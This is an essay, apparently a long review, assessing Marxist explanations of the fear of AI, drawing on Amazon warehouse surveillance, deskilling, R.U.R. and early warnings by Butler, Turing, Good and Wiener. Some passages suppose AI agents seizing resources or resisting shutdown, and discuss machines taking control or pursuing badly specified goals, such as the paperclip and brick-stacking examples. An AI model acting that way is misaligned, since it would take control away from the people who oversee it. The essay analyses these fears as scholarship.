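Villarreal also attacks the idea of a will that nobody is free to resist. He thinks history has refuted Marx's picture of the capitalist as capital personified. If capital drove its owners, they would have had to keep investing and expanding industry. In his account, by 1979 continuing to do so would have driven profits so low that capitalists would have disappeared as a class. Instead, they invested less, let industry decay and survived. Owners who don't compete too fiercely with one another could do this, he argues, because they can decide together whether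 to invest, while workers have no such choice about whether to work.

The objection only partly succeeds. An owner who closes a mill and lends out the money at interest has stopped building up industry, but he is still seeking profit. Marx also has a formula for this case, M–M′, in which money yields more money without being used to produce goods. Blix and Glimmer write about pressure towards profit, so decaying factories don't directly count against their claim. Villarreal also grants that they mostly apply the idea more narrowly, to the pressure to automate and intensify work, and he agrees that this pressure has shaped AI.

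He does weaken the claim that no executive could choose otherwise. If owners with few rivals can jointly decide to invest less, the pressure depends on the level of competition, which varies between industries and can change with the law. Blix and Glimmer observe that people in business answer every ethical worry with some version of "If we don't do it, someone else will." That may be fair in a market with hundreds of small firms, but it's partly an excuse where a handful of companies could reach an agreement or accept a rule that binds them all. An account in which the will belongs to nobody makes that excuse sound better than it is.

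Matthew Kirschenbaum, who holds a chair in artificial intelligence and English at the University of Virginia, reviewed the book more warmly for Critical Inquiry. In a passage that Blix and Glimmer's publisher reprints, he calls it perhaps the first book to propose a real "structural homology", or shared underlying form, between AI and capitalism. He adds that the AI future is exactly as inevitable as capitalism itself. But two things can share a form, as a bat's wing and a human hand do, without fear of one being fear of the other. If he is right, the homology would explain why the story of the machine reminds people of capitalism, but it would not be enough to show that superintelligence stands for capital.

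### Language models as a kind of market

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI with markets without relying on Marx or any theory of capital's will. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), written with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans and published in the journal *Science*, starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices. A price condenses what a great many producers and buyers know into one number, so a buyer doesn't need to understand how the goods were made. Bureaucracies condense societies into categories in a similar way. A language model condenses an enormous body of human writing and, like a price, loses much of the detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants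 through a machine.

Farrell and colleagues also explain why people see a mind there. Large social systems are hard to think about, and people have always passed on information through stories about characters, so they treat states and markets as characters too. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. This is close to what Blix and Glimmer take from Fisher and Bender. The agreement is mildly encouraging for Blix and Glimmer because the two groups hold different theories, but neither group tested the view.

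Blix and Glimmer see the drive for profit behind the imagined character. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) puts markets, bureaucracies and even democracy there too, and holds that none of them has intentions. One of its examples, from the historian William Cronon, is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers and then blended good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. The farmers felt they were being robbed but had trouble explaining how. The trade was a faceless system of the kind Blix and Glimmer have in mind, but particular people profited from it, and it was useful to ask who they were.

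Farrell and Shalizi also trace the fear to a different origin, the science fiction of the 1990s, and above all to Vernor Vinge, who predicted a "Singularity" in which machines would rapidly outgrow humanity. They mention "complicated social and cultural reasons" for its hold on the people who build AI, but they don't offer a class analysis of it. *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, published in Compact, tries to supply one. Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might wake up, networks might wake up together with their users, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the first leaves humans out, and it is the one people remember. The essay explains this with the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács, who held that under capitalism people's own labour confronts them as an independent thing that controls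 them. It argues that the first route became the popular version of the Singularity because it fits this illusion best.

A more mundane explanation is that computers improved much faster than brains did. The writer replies that closer links between people and computers match events since 1993 better than superhuman machines do, but this was easier to argue when most software acted only after someone typed something.

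The same change is a problem for Farrell and Shalizi. In the Science article, they and their co-authors granted that artificial agents were possible in principle, but thought that existing systems were very far from human abilities and that making language models bigger wouldn't turn them into agents. In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi still call it a "category error" to see these models as self-motivated agents in the making, and they cite research suggesting that the models grow more incoherent as they reason for longer. Yet AI systems built around language models now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, choosing their own steps and correcting their own mistakes. The library card catalogues to which the Science article compared language models can do none of this. These systems may lack intentions in the full human sense, but the doom argument doesn't require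 them, because a system that plans and acts effectively towards the wrong result is dangerous without them.

### What could tell the two explanations apart

Some of Blix and Glimmer's premises are close to plain observation. Firms in competitive markets are under pressure to make profits, people read intentions into text, and people look for somebody to blame when a system hurts them. But it is too strong to call a process with nobody in charge "radically unthinkable". Marx wrote about such a process at length, and a tenant who blames the housing market for her rent is also thinking about one.

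The conclusion rests on the last two steps, which are interpretation. The chapter offers no evidence that anyone merged the will of capital with the author of a chatbot's text. Its main example is the paperclip story, which Bostrom published in 2003, long before anyone could hold much of a conversation with a machine, and the paperclip machine doesn't talk. So the merger can't explain where the story came from. It might explain why the story spread once chatbots arrived, but the software was also becoming much more capable by then, which would have made people take the story more seriously anyway.

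AI agents also undermine the premise that technology moves by itself only as capital. Blix and Glimmer could reply that companies own the agents and run them for profit. But an agent can be both capital and a technology that acts by itself, and its ownership can't show which of the two people fear. It would help to know when agents go wrong. If they seized resources or resisted shutdown mainly when their task was to make money, or when competition had pushed their developers to skimp on testing, that would suggest that the frightening behaviour comes from capital. If they did so just as often in university laboratories, on tasks with no commercial purpose, then people would have something to fear that a change of owner would not remove. The brick-stacking system that learned to stand a brick on end is a small, harmless example of a failure without a commercial cause, since its mistake came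 from a badly chosen reward and no one stood to profit from it.

Horning argues in *The reified mind* that capital is compelled to use every technology for the same ultimate purposes, whatever the technology can do. He may be right about how companies will use AI, but using this argument to explain the fear of AI would mean treating the abilities of AI agents as irrelevant without examining them. Blix and Glimmer can't consistently dismiss those abilities, because they say that AI has to be understood both as capital and as a tool with its own properties.

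Facts about machines alone can't settle whether Blix and Glimmer's explanation of why people fear AI is right, since people can fear a real danger for bad reasons. An experiment on people would test it more directly. Researchers could describe the same powerful system to one group as a program that holds conversations and to another as silent control software. If Blix and Glimmer are right, the talking version should frighten people more and make them more likely to expect a ruthless drive for growth. The difference should be largest among people who already speak of markets and companies as if they had minds. If people simply fear what AI might do, their fear should depend on what they learn about the system's abilities and how well its makers control it, whether or not it talks.

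## Amazon's warehouses and the fear of automated supervision

Later in their book, Blix and Glimmer turn from the pressure for profit that everyone feels to the position claim, which is that professionals and managers are afraid of being treated like the workers below them. Their main example is an Amazon warehouse.

### The stower and the cameras

In Amazon's warehouses, robots carry shelving units to workers called stowers, who put products on the shelves. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The eyes of Amazon* (2022) draws on interviews with 33 current and former employees to describe the system that watches stowers. Amazon was introducing it at Bolton, in north-west England, in the summer of 2020, under the internal name Nike. Three cameras point at each stowing station, and software works out where on the shelf each product went. Stowers mostly no longer need a handheld scanner,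 which saves seconds on each item, but they have to stay in view and use "clean and straight movements" so that the software can follow them.

Amazon says the software is 95 per cent accurate. The remaining cases go to reviewers in India and Costa Rica, who watch the footage and mark where the product ended up. A reviewer may get through 8,000 videos a day, and some earn as little as £212 a month. Software times the reviewers too. In one ranking of 25 reviewers, the fastest averaged 5.7 seconds a video and the slowest 13, and the bottom four names were in red. Only one of the nine stowers who spoke to the Bureau knew that people abroad might see footage from their station.

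Supervisors inside the warehouse impose the consequences. A former supervisor in California, whom the Bureau calls Jade, often began her day with reports of stowing errors, many of them from the new cameras. Stowers had thirty or forty rules to follow, and enough errors could lead to a written warning. Amazon disputes this, saying that it uses the cameras only to keep track of stock and that the Bureau chose a handful of unrepresentative anecdotes. Supervisors also check how many items a stower handles per hour and how long he spends "off task". One stower in Michigan got a written warning over about four minutes, although he explained that he had felt unwell and gone to get medication.

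### From the camera to Skynet

Blix and Glimmer ask which AI is scarier: one that does a job high in the hierarchy but easy to automate, or one that does a job low in the hierarchy but hard to automate. Villarreal quotes their answer at length, and it comes down to five steps:

1. Watching stowers ranks above stowing, because it goes with power over people.
2. Amazon automated the watching first because it was easier. Stowers have to know the rules for placing items, so recognising a correct placement takes only part of the skill of stowing.
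3. Society nevertheless justifies the higher rank, after the fact, by associating it with intelligence.
4. The watching system therefore reminds people of Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the stowing robot does not.
5. People high in the hierarchy find the thought of being treated like those at the bottom as scary as the thought of death.

The first step conflates watching workers with having power over them, which Amazon keeps separate. The reviewers in Hyderabad and Bengaluru watch stowers all day, but they have almost no power over them and are paid less. The supervisor who can issue a warning has the power, and that supervisor is still a person. Blix says much the same in a podcast interview, Convergence Magazine's *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, where he calls the scoring of stowers a "low level oversight task" and adds that the scores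 still go to a manager. The book also discusses the outsourced reviewers. But the argument depends on the automated job being prestigious, and Amazon automated a part of supervision that carries no prestige.

Much of this watching may never have been a manager's job. Seema Patel of Stanford Law School says in The Guardian's *You feel like you're in prison* (2024) that such systems let an employer monitor and discipline hundreds of thousands of workers in a way that no group of human managers could. To that extent, the cameras added supervision without taking any away from managers.

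The second step's conclusion is sound, but its reasoning is doubtful. A stower knows where she put a box, while a reviewer has to work it out from a video, so the reviewer's skill isn't just part of hers. A better explanation is that watching was easier to automate because it doesn't require hands. Supervision also includes work unrelated to stowing, such as deciding whether to believe a man who says he was ill, which Amazon left to managers.

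Amazon has since started to automate stowing too. In May 2025 it presented Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that can push items aside on a crowded shelf to make room for another. People still handle the items it can't manage. The cameras came about five years earlier, so the order in Blix and Glimmer's example still holds. But the example no longer contrasts a job machines can do with one they can't. If robots like Vulcan become common, it will show only that one kind of automation took a few years longer.

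The third step has good historical support. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) recalls how writers in the 1990s revived the IQ test to present class differences as natural, most notoriously in *The Bell Curve*. He also notes that Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who built one of the first artificial neural networks in the 1950s, adapted its mathematics from the statistics of mental testing. Someone who believes he owes his position to his intelligence stands to lose his pride as well as his salary when a machine does his work. This is the most plausible part of Blix and Glimmer's psychological account, but it applies to any automation of mental work. A program that translates contracts or writes software would hurt such a person's pride as much as one that supervises, so the third step gives no special role to supervision.

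### Deskilling, from the machinist to the manager

Blix and Glimmer also have an economic reason to think that people in the middle will fall, which comes from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Blix recommends it to anyone who wants to read only one book about AI.

Braverman took one of his main ideas from Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers. Babbage observed in 1832 that a craftsman who does a whole job alone must be skilled enough for its hardest part, so his employer pays for that skill even while he does the easy parts. By dividing the job among several people, the employer can buy exactly as much skill as each part needs. Braverman called this the Babbage principle. He then examined the "scientific management" of the American engineer Frederick Taylor and, in Pasquinelli's summary, found three principles in it. Managers collect the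 workers' knowledge and turn it into rules, so that production no longer depends on the workers' skill. They move planning into a separate office. They then use their monopoly on that knowledge to control each step of the work. Taylor wanted most workers to receive written instructions prepared at least a day ahead.

Blix illustrates the result with a machinist who cuts complicated metal parts. The employer buys a computer-controlled cutting machine, which takes a digital model of the part and calculates the path of the drill bits. The machinist may still know how to cut the part by hand, but the employer no longer has to pay him for knowing it. Blix calls this deskilling, and he compares it with an ordinary gain in productivity. The labour cost of a part is

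hourly wage × hours per part.

If the machinist earns $30 an hour and needs an hour for each part, the employer can halve the cost in either of two ways:

| | Hourly wage | Time per part | Labour cost per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $30 | 1 hour | $30 |
| Faster work | $30 | half an hour | $15 |
| Cheaper worker | $15 | 1 hour | $15 |

Blix concludes that productivity and deskilling look exactly the same to capital. But the machinist still earns $30 an hour when productivity rises, provided his employer finds enough work for him, whereas deskilling cuts his pay by $15 an hour.

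Faster work and lower wages are not quite the same for the employer either, because labour is only one of his costs. Suppose the workshop also costs $20 an hour in rent and machinery. Faster work halves that cost per part as well, so the total is $25 a part. With the cheaper worker it is $35, because each part still takes a full hour of workshop time. An employer who can choose has a reason to prefer faster work. Blix is right, though, that nothing in the accounts counts against cutting the wage, and an employer who can do both will pay $7.50 a part for labour.

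According to Blix, the process then repeats. Somebody has to program the cutting machine, and for a while that person has a scarce skill and a good wage. The employer will pay that wage only if he saves more elsewhere, since paying the programmer $20 more to save $15 on the machinist would lose him $5. Later, the employer looks to cut the cost of the programmer's skill too. Blix sees the same process in the warehouse, where software is now deskilling the managers whose job was to deskill the stowers.

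Professionals already face milder versions of this supervision. The website A Working Library mentions software engineers whose employers count the code changes they submit, and doctors who are measured by their patients' blood pressure. It also argues that a whole occupation can be deskilled at once. A copywriter may write as well as ever and still lose pay, because many other people can now do a passable version of her job with a chatbot. Blix and Glimmer joke that the extra value of the "10x engineer", the legendary programmer worth ten ordinary ones, is the wages of the nine people the company no longer employs.

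Villarreal disagrees about what companies are doing. He thinks they mostly use AI to get more work out of fewer skilled people, as in software engineering, rather than to bring the least skilled up to standard. That is also bad for workers, but in Blix's terms it is closer to speeding up work than to making workers cheaper. Villarreal also thinks AI can make people more capable, and reports that he used it to write a useful program within a few days in a programming language he hardly knew. That might worry professional programmers, because skills that amateurs can pick up in a few days don't command high wages.

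Professionals have ordinary reasons to worry about their jobs, and they can say so plainly. Blix himself remarks that artists immediately recognised the threat from AI and objected to it. If artists can say that AI threatens their livelihoods, it is unclear why an engineer or a manager with the same worry would talk about human extinction instead. Blix and Glimmer might answer that artists find the worry less embarrassing to admit because they never claimed that their intelligence ranked them above anyone. But the warehouse example doesn't show that anybody is disguising worry about their job as fear of extinction.

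### How much supervision software now does

Surveys differ widely on how common automated supervision is, depending on whom they ask. For *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms had software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90 per cent said theirs had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40 per cent in Japan. More than three quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the fifteen tools listed.

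The definition is very broad, however. It covers tasks from drawing up rosters to punishing poor work, and a tool counts even if it uses no AI and merely collects data. Only 35 per cent of firms in the four European countries had tools to evaluate performance, and only 14 per cent of firms across all six countries had tools to punish poor work.

Workers report less algorithmic management than firms do. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, surveyed people of working age in every member state for *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). It found that software sets the schedules of 24 per cent of workers and allocates the tasks of 21 per cent. The two surveys are consistent because a firm can own a tool that affects only some of its staff. Automatic instructions are most common among industrial operators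 and least common among managers, professionals and people in elementary jobs. Automatic evaluation is most common among clerical workers.

Few European managers, then, receive orders from software. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) found that where such systems are used, they harm workers in routine manual jobs more than those in intellectual ones. They also found the harm almost entirely in central and eastern Europe, and concluded that labour market institutions can prevent it. If they are right, a professional who dreads being treated like a stower has at least as much reason to worry about labour law as about software.

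Even people with degrees have some reason to fear ending up like a stower, because some professionals already get this treatment. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes the online platform workforce, which includes software developers and teachers, as largely invisible. In the same survey, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), three quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens.

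Managers who use the software are mostly content with it. In the OECD survey, 60 per cent said that it improved their decisions, partly because it gave them more autonomy. Nearly two thirds had at least one concern, most often that nobody was clearly accountable when the software made a mistake. These answers don't suggest dread, but the survey asked about software that managers use on other people. Managers who welcome a camera that watches stowers may still hate the idea of being watched themselves.

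Managers do have reason to fear for their jobs. Gallup notes that Amazon has publicly discussed cutting management roles to save money. HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) reports Gallup data showing that the average American manager had 12.1 direct subordinates in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier and 50 per cent more than in 2013. According to Allwork.Space's *Managers are being stretched thin as average team size jumps* (2026), most of the latest rise comes from very large teams, and two thirds of managers still oversee fewer than ten people. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, reports a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which 41 per cent of employees said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year.

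It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. InternetUA's *Компанії масово скорочують керівників через ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on a later Korn Ferry survey, says that 42 per cent of companies had cut management posts within two years, and lists AI, lower costs and quicker decisions among the reasons. Fortune (2026) calls AI "both the cause and justification" of the cuts. The research firm Gartner forecast that a fifth of companies would remove more than half their middle managers by the end of 2026, according to Turner's *The middle manager cuts saving you millions today will cost you everything* (2026). In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 14 per cent of companies said AI had reduced their total employment and two thirds reported little or no change, according to Rike and Buchanan's *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (2026).

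These cuts support the position claim less than they seem to. Blix and Glimmer's fifth step is about managers being treated like stowers, not about managers losing their jobs. When a company dismisses one manager and gives that manager's team to another, it hasn't put the remaining manager under a camera. The cuts also came long after Bostrom wrote about paperclips, so at most they could explain why managers in the 2020s were ready to listen.

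### Automating the chief executive

Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, thinks that if supervision can be automated from the bottom up, the automation logically continues all the way to the top. His essay in The Ideas Letter is titled *Automate the C-Suite*, after the business slang for the chief executive and other senior officers.

Weatherby argues from the history of optimisation, the mathematics of finding the option with the best score. In the late 1940s George Dantzig devised the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to a problem with many linear constraints. Economists of the same period came to describe rational choice as maximisation, and machine learning is optimisation over data. Weatherby treats these as a single development. Factory machinery replaced manual labour and left management in place, but he sees no such divide between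 an office worker with a spreadsheet and the chief executive, since both make decisions from numbers. A machine that makes those decisions better could replace either.

Weatherby's main example is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business in Anthropic's office and in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. The model ordered a live fish, gave away a PlayStation "for marketing purposes" and failed to make a profit. Anthropic then added a second model as chief executive, named Seymour Cash, which lectured the first about discipline and spent late nights discussing "eternal transcendence" with it. Results improved, but Anthropic thought this might have happened despite the new chief executive. Weatherby finds the move toward automating management more telling than the comic failures. He reads stories about AI doom as the myths of a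 class of executives who sense that capitalism no longer needs them.

He doesn't, however, expect chief executives to disappear, and says they probably shouldn't. He also thinks companies are using AI to extend their control over middle managers while protecting the people at the top. These reservations fit Blix and Glimmer's argument better than his own.

Weatherby also treats executives and the wealthy as one class, though automation would affect them differently. If software replaced a hired chief executive, she would lose her job, while the company's owner would keep the profits and save her salary. On Weatherby's account, hired executives should therefore fear AI more than founders who control their companies. He also quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off". Someone still has to decide how much profit to give up for safety or decent working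 conditions, and that is a large part of what executives are supposed to do.

Calling these stories myths raises a more serious problem. A company that let software make its top decisions would give a machine control over money, contracts and staff, and the doom argument is about what such a machine might do if it had the wrong goals. Anthropic's Logan Graham described Project Vend as preparation for a time when people want to hand large parts of a business to models. If Weatherby is right that capitalism tends towards automated executives, executives may well dislike the idea for selfish reasons, but he has also described one way people could lose control.

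### What Villarreal thinks people fear

Villarreal accepts much of what Blix and Glimmer say about surveillance, but he objects to the link they draw between the cameras and Skynet. He doubts that people fear automated surveillance more than they fear robots doing menial work, citing the comments under any YouTube video from Boston Dynamics, a company known for agile robots. This is weak evidence, since people who comment on robot videos are not a cross-section of the public, but Blix and Glimmer offer nothing better. Warehouse surveillance is also not much like Skynet, which starts a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt down the survivors.

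Villarreal's own explanation is that people fear general capabilities, which any agent could use for any purpose. On his account, a robot that moves well will always make people nervous, and a more dexterous one will make them more nervous. This explains the warehouse fairly well. The Nike cameras can find a product on a shelf and do little else, so they might eliminate a stower's job without making anyone think of the end of the world. A machine that can do almost anything a person can is more likely to raise that fear. His account also fits the doom argument, which depends on machines being broadly competent and doesn't require them to supervise anyone.

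It doesn't rule out the position claim altogether. A stower has good reason to fear the camera more than a robot on YouTube, because the camera already affects his life. In the podcast interview, Blix says that a warehouse worker "really has an AI" in power over him, even though Amazon's interests and a human manager stand behind it. That is a fair description of the job, but the worker fears something that is already happening to him, while the fifth step is about a professional's fear of something that might happen. Even if both fears are real, the example doesn't connect the professional's fear with extinction. The only link is the comparison with death, which Blix and Glimmer assert without evidence.

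Villarreal complains that the book ignores the arguments for doom. He also says that the movement behind them began almost twenty years ago among isolated teenagers interested in science, who met on internet forums such as LessWrong. He gives no figures, but if he is even roughly right, many of the people who developed the doom argument supervised nobody and had no rank to lose.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a reason for fearing AI that bears directly on deskilling. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he says that AI systems' signs of awareness of their own situation are a symptom of something very complex inside them "which we can neither fully explain or predict". He finds that frightening whether or not the systems are conscious. Clark helps to run a company that sells AI, so readers may discount his judgment somewhat. But Blix accepts the same fact,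 saying in the interview that researchers know what a language model does during training but don't really know what it learns.

Blix fits this into the history of deskilling, in which knowledge keeps moving from workers to machines. An office worker doesn't know how an email server works, but she can assume that an expert does. With AI, he says, it seems as if no one knows anymore. He discusses how this makes AI seem inevitable, but not what it does to Braverman's account of control. In Taylor's factory, the knowledge that machinists lost went to the planning office, where managers used it to direct the work. Researchers are trying to learn how AI systems work inside, as Villarreal points out, and the systems' answers are usually easy enough to understand. But to the extent that the researchers fail, the knowledge has left the workers without reaching the managers, which gives managers a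 reason, independent of their rank, to fear losing control.

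## R.U.R. and the fear that workers will rise against their masters

In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, managers lose control of their robot workers and are killed. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. It is more openly about employers and their workers than any other famous story of machine revolt, so it is the best case for reading the fear of AI as fear of a workers' uprising.

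### The factory on the island

The English version of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923) is set on a remote island, at a factory that makes artificial people for sale. The general manager, Harry Domin, tells a visitor that their designer, an engineer named Rossum, wanted the best worker for practical purposes, meaning the cheapest. Rossum left out abilities that work doesn't require, such as playing the piano or feeling happy. A robot costs $150 fully dressed, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half workmen. Busman, who runs the business side, expects factories that don't buy robots to "go pop like chestnuts". The island's bricklayers, typist and clerks are all robots, and only the managers are human.

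Ten years later, human workers are the first to rebel. In America they smash the robots that have replaced them, and people arm the robots to put the rebellion down. Governments then buy robots as soldiers. Human births stop, and universities petition for fewer robots, but the company's shareholders refuse. Radius, a robot who runs the library, stops working. "You only give orders," he tells Helena, Domin's wife, and says he wants to be master over people. Soon a ship brings leaflets in which the robots' first international organisation orders robots everywhere to kill all human beings, preserve the factories, railways and mines, and go back to work.

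The managers respond much as a Marxist would expect. Domin plans a factory in every country, each making robots of a different colour and language, so that robots will hate one another and leave humanity alone. He and his colleagues also expect to bargain with the robots using the only written instructions for making them. This would be the monopoly on knowledge that Braverman described, but they discover that Helena has burned the papers. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom Radius spares because he "works with his hands like the Robots". Alquist is a manager too, as head of the building department, but he wears mason's overalls and has lime on his hands. Radius tells him that he will build for the robots from now on.

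While they wait for the attack, the managers argue about who is to blame. Alquist blames all of them for pursuing profit and progress. Dr Gall, the head of research, confesses that he secretly made a few hundred robots more irritable and more human, because Helena hoped they would then understand people better. Busman answers that Gall changed only one robot in a million, and that the sheer number of robots made the disaster inevitable. He doesn't think the managers chose that number either: "It's the demand that controls the output." A century later, Blix and Glimmer described a will that belongs to nobody in much the same way.

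The class reading leaves out parts of the play. The robots kill human workers along with the shareholders, so a factory worker in the audience had reason to dislike them without fearing revolution. Radius rebels because he resents having a master, but ordinary robots don't resent anything, and the robot typist would let Domin's staff cut her open. Bostrom's paperclip machine is more like the typist than like Radius, since it bears nobody ill will. Čapek comes closer to Bostrom in the epilogue, where the robots run nine million spindles and have no room left for what they have made. Alquist asks whom it is all for, and Radius says they thought it was for future generations, which they can't produce. But this pointless production comes after the revolt and doesn't cause it. *R.U.R.* is good evidence that people have imagined machines as rebellious workers, but much weaker evidence that this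 is what worries people who argue that AI is dangerous because its goals may be badly chosen.

### Intelligence as a title to rule

In their leaflets, the robots claim to be stronger and more intelligent than man, whom they call a parasite. The philosopher Stephen Cave, who directs a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, thinks ruling groups have long justified their power by claiming to be more intelligent. He writes in his 2017 essay *Intelligence* that calling people intelligent or unintelligent is always also "a judgment on what they are permitted to do".

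In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that reason marks some people out to rule and that those who lack it are slaves by nature. He ranked men above women, and men who use their minds above men who work with their bodies. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified power by birth or divine right instead. The argument from intellect returned in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted a substitute for hereditary rule and colonisers a justification for conquest. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", argued that the poor were poor because they were less intelligent. American psychologists who shared his views then spread IQ testing, and during the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races, though he later admitted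 that his analysis was baseless.

Given this history, Cave finds it understandable that people expect intelligent machines to enslave them. He thinks it also explains why the loudest voices on superintelligence belong to affluent white men, as the researcher Kate Crawford observed. They have the most to lose, because they must either submit to a more intelligent machine or abandon the idea that intelligence entitles anyone to rule. He explains the public concern for lawyers and journalists similarly, since intelligence has long been the mark of the professional elite. However, he expects AI to do more harm to people who are already marginalised.

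For Blix and Glimmer, workers and owners fear the same uprising for different reasons, because it represents alienation to workers and revolt to owners. On Cave's account, some people fear it more than others, depending on rank based on intellect rather than ownership. An heir who owns a factory and has never claimed to be clever should worry a good deal if Blix and Glimmer are right, but not much if Cave is. A badly paid professor who is proud of her mind should be among the most frightened people on Cave's account, even if she owns nothing and employs nobody.

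Cave explains the fear of losing a claim to rule, but conquerors don't need one. European colonisers cited their intellect to justify their rule, but they won with better weapons, and Cave himself writes that their technology was both a means of conquest and an excuse for it. The doom argument is about the means of conquest. Anyone who knows this history has reason to fear anything technologically superior to them, and the descendants of colonised peoples have the most reason. Cave suggests that people outside the elite may worry less about superintelligence because others who claim to be superior already oppress them. They could just as well worry more, because they know how encounters with technologically superior powers have ended.

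### Warnings before there was an industry

Both readings concern what the story means to people who already know it. The story's origin helps in judging the claim that it is useful, since nobody could have told it to advertise AI before anyone sold AI. Scott Alexander told Chiang that the idea didn't come from Silicon Valley, and it was on record long before the people he named.

One of the earliest warnings is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in June 1863 in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Samuel Butler, who signed it "Cellarius", was a sheep farmer in his twenties and later became a novelist. He argued that machines were developing faster than plants or animals and would come to keep people as people keep horses and dogs. He expected them to be kind, because they would need people to feed and repair them and couldn't eat us as we do sheep. He thought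 the process had already begun, with more men every day "bound down as slaves to tend them", and he called for the destruction of every machine. It is unclear how seriously he meant this. The line about tending machines describes factory labour and suits a class reading, but most of the letter applies Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier. Butler also had no machines to sell and published the warning under a pseudonym.

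Alan Turing, a founder of computer science who had read Butler, was teaching mathematics at Manchester in 1951 when he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In the same talk he predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, which is a version of the position claim made more than seventy years before Blix and Glimmer. Turing thought these intellectuals were probably wrong about their jobs, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand the machines. He based the idea that machines might take over on the observation that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and didn't treat the intellectuals' worry as its source.

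I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, explained how the takeover might happen quickly. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM's research arm, he said that a good enough machine could design a better one and so set off an "explosion". The result might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still.

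Good fits the usefulness claim more easily than the other early writers. He had an audience at IBM, and, as Gizmodo points out, people who quote his 1965 paper usually leave out its opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A researcher also gains some importance if his subject is going to decide the fate of humanity. But according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Good held research posts at an Oxford college and a computer laboratory when he published the paper. He had no such machine to sell, and a technical lecture to IBM's researchers would have been an unlikely place to advertise one.

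### Wiener's letter to Reuther

In 1949 a large industrial company asked Norbert Wiener for advice on automatic control. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He would have recommended a cheap, fast computer that took readings from instruments, moved machinery accordingly and checked the results. He expected this to lead to factories without employees, and he refused the job because he feared the consequences.

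In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) warns Reuther, who led the American car workers' union, that machines would replace labour "on the level not of energy, but of judgment", and that under the existing industrial system the unemployment could only be disastrous. He explains that refusing to help wasn't enough, because somebody else would soon suggest the same thing. He offers to support the union, without payment, in either helping to make the machines and securing the profits for an organisation that served labour, or trying to suppress the idea altogether. He holds that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept the conditions of slave labour, whether the slaves are human or mechanical.

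Wiener guessed that the crisis would come within ten to twenty years, and it didn't. His warnings still brought him some fame, though he had turned down the more obvious reward. TIME's *Come the Revolution* reported that hard-headed businessmen were listening to him and that a management society had made him guest of honour at a dinner in Manhattan.

Wiener's letter to Reuther is entirely about jobs. He took up the danger of machines taking control in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He pointed out that after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, draughts programs could already beat the people who wrote them. He also warned that machines worked so fast that people might not understand what was going wrong until it was too late to stop it. A machine trained on a war game might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival,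 if the rules for victory didn't match what the country wanted.

He also gave a commercial example. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may realise six months too late that he should have stopped, and go bankrupt with a vast stock of bottles that nobody will buy. This is an early version of Bostrom's paperclip machine, and it is just as poor a symbol of capital, since it ruins the capitalist who owns it. Cave's explanation doesn't fit it either, since nobody could mistake a bottle machine for an intellectual superior. Cambridge Blog's *Warning intelligence not included* (2017), which cites Cave, locates the near-term danger in machines too stupid for the independence people give them.

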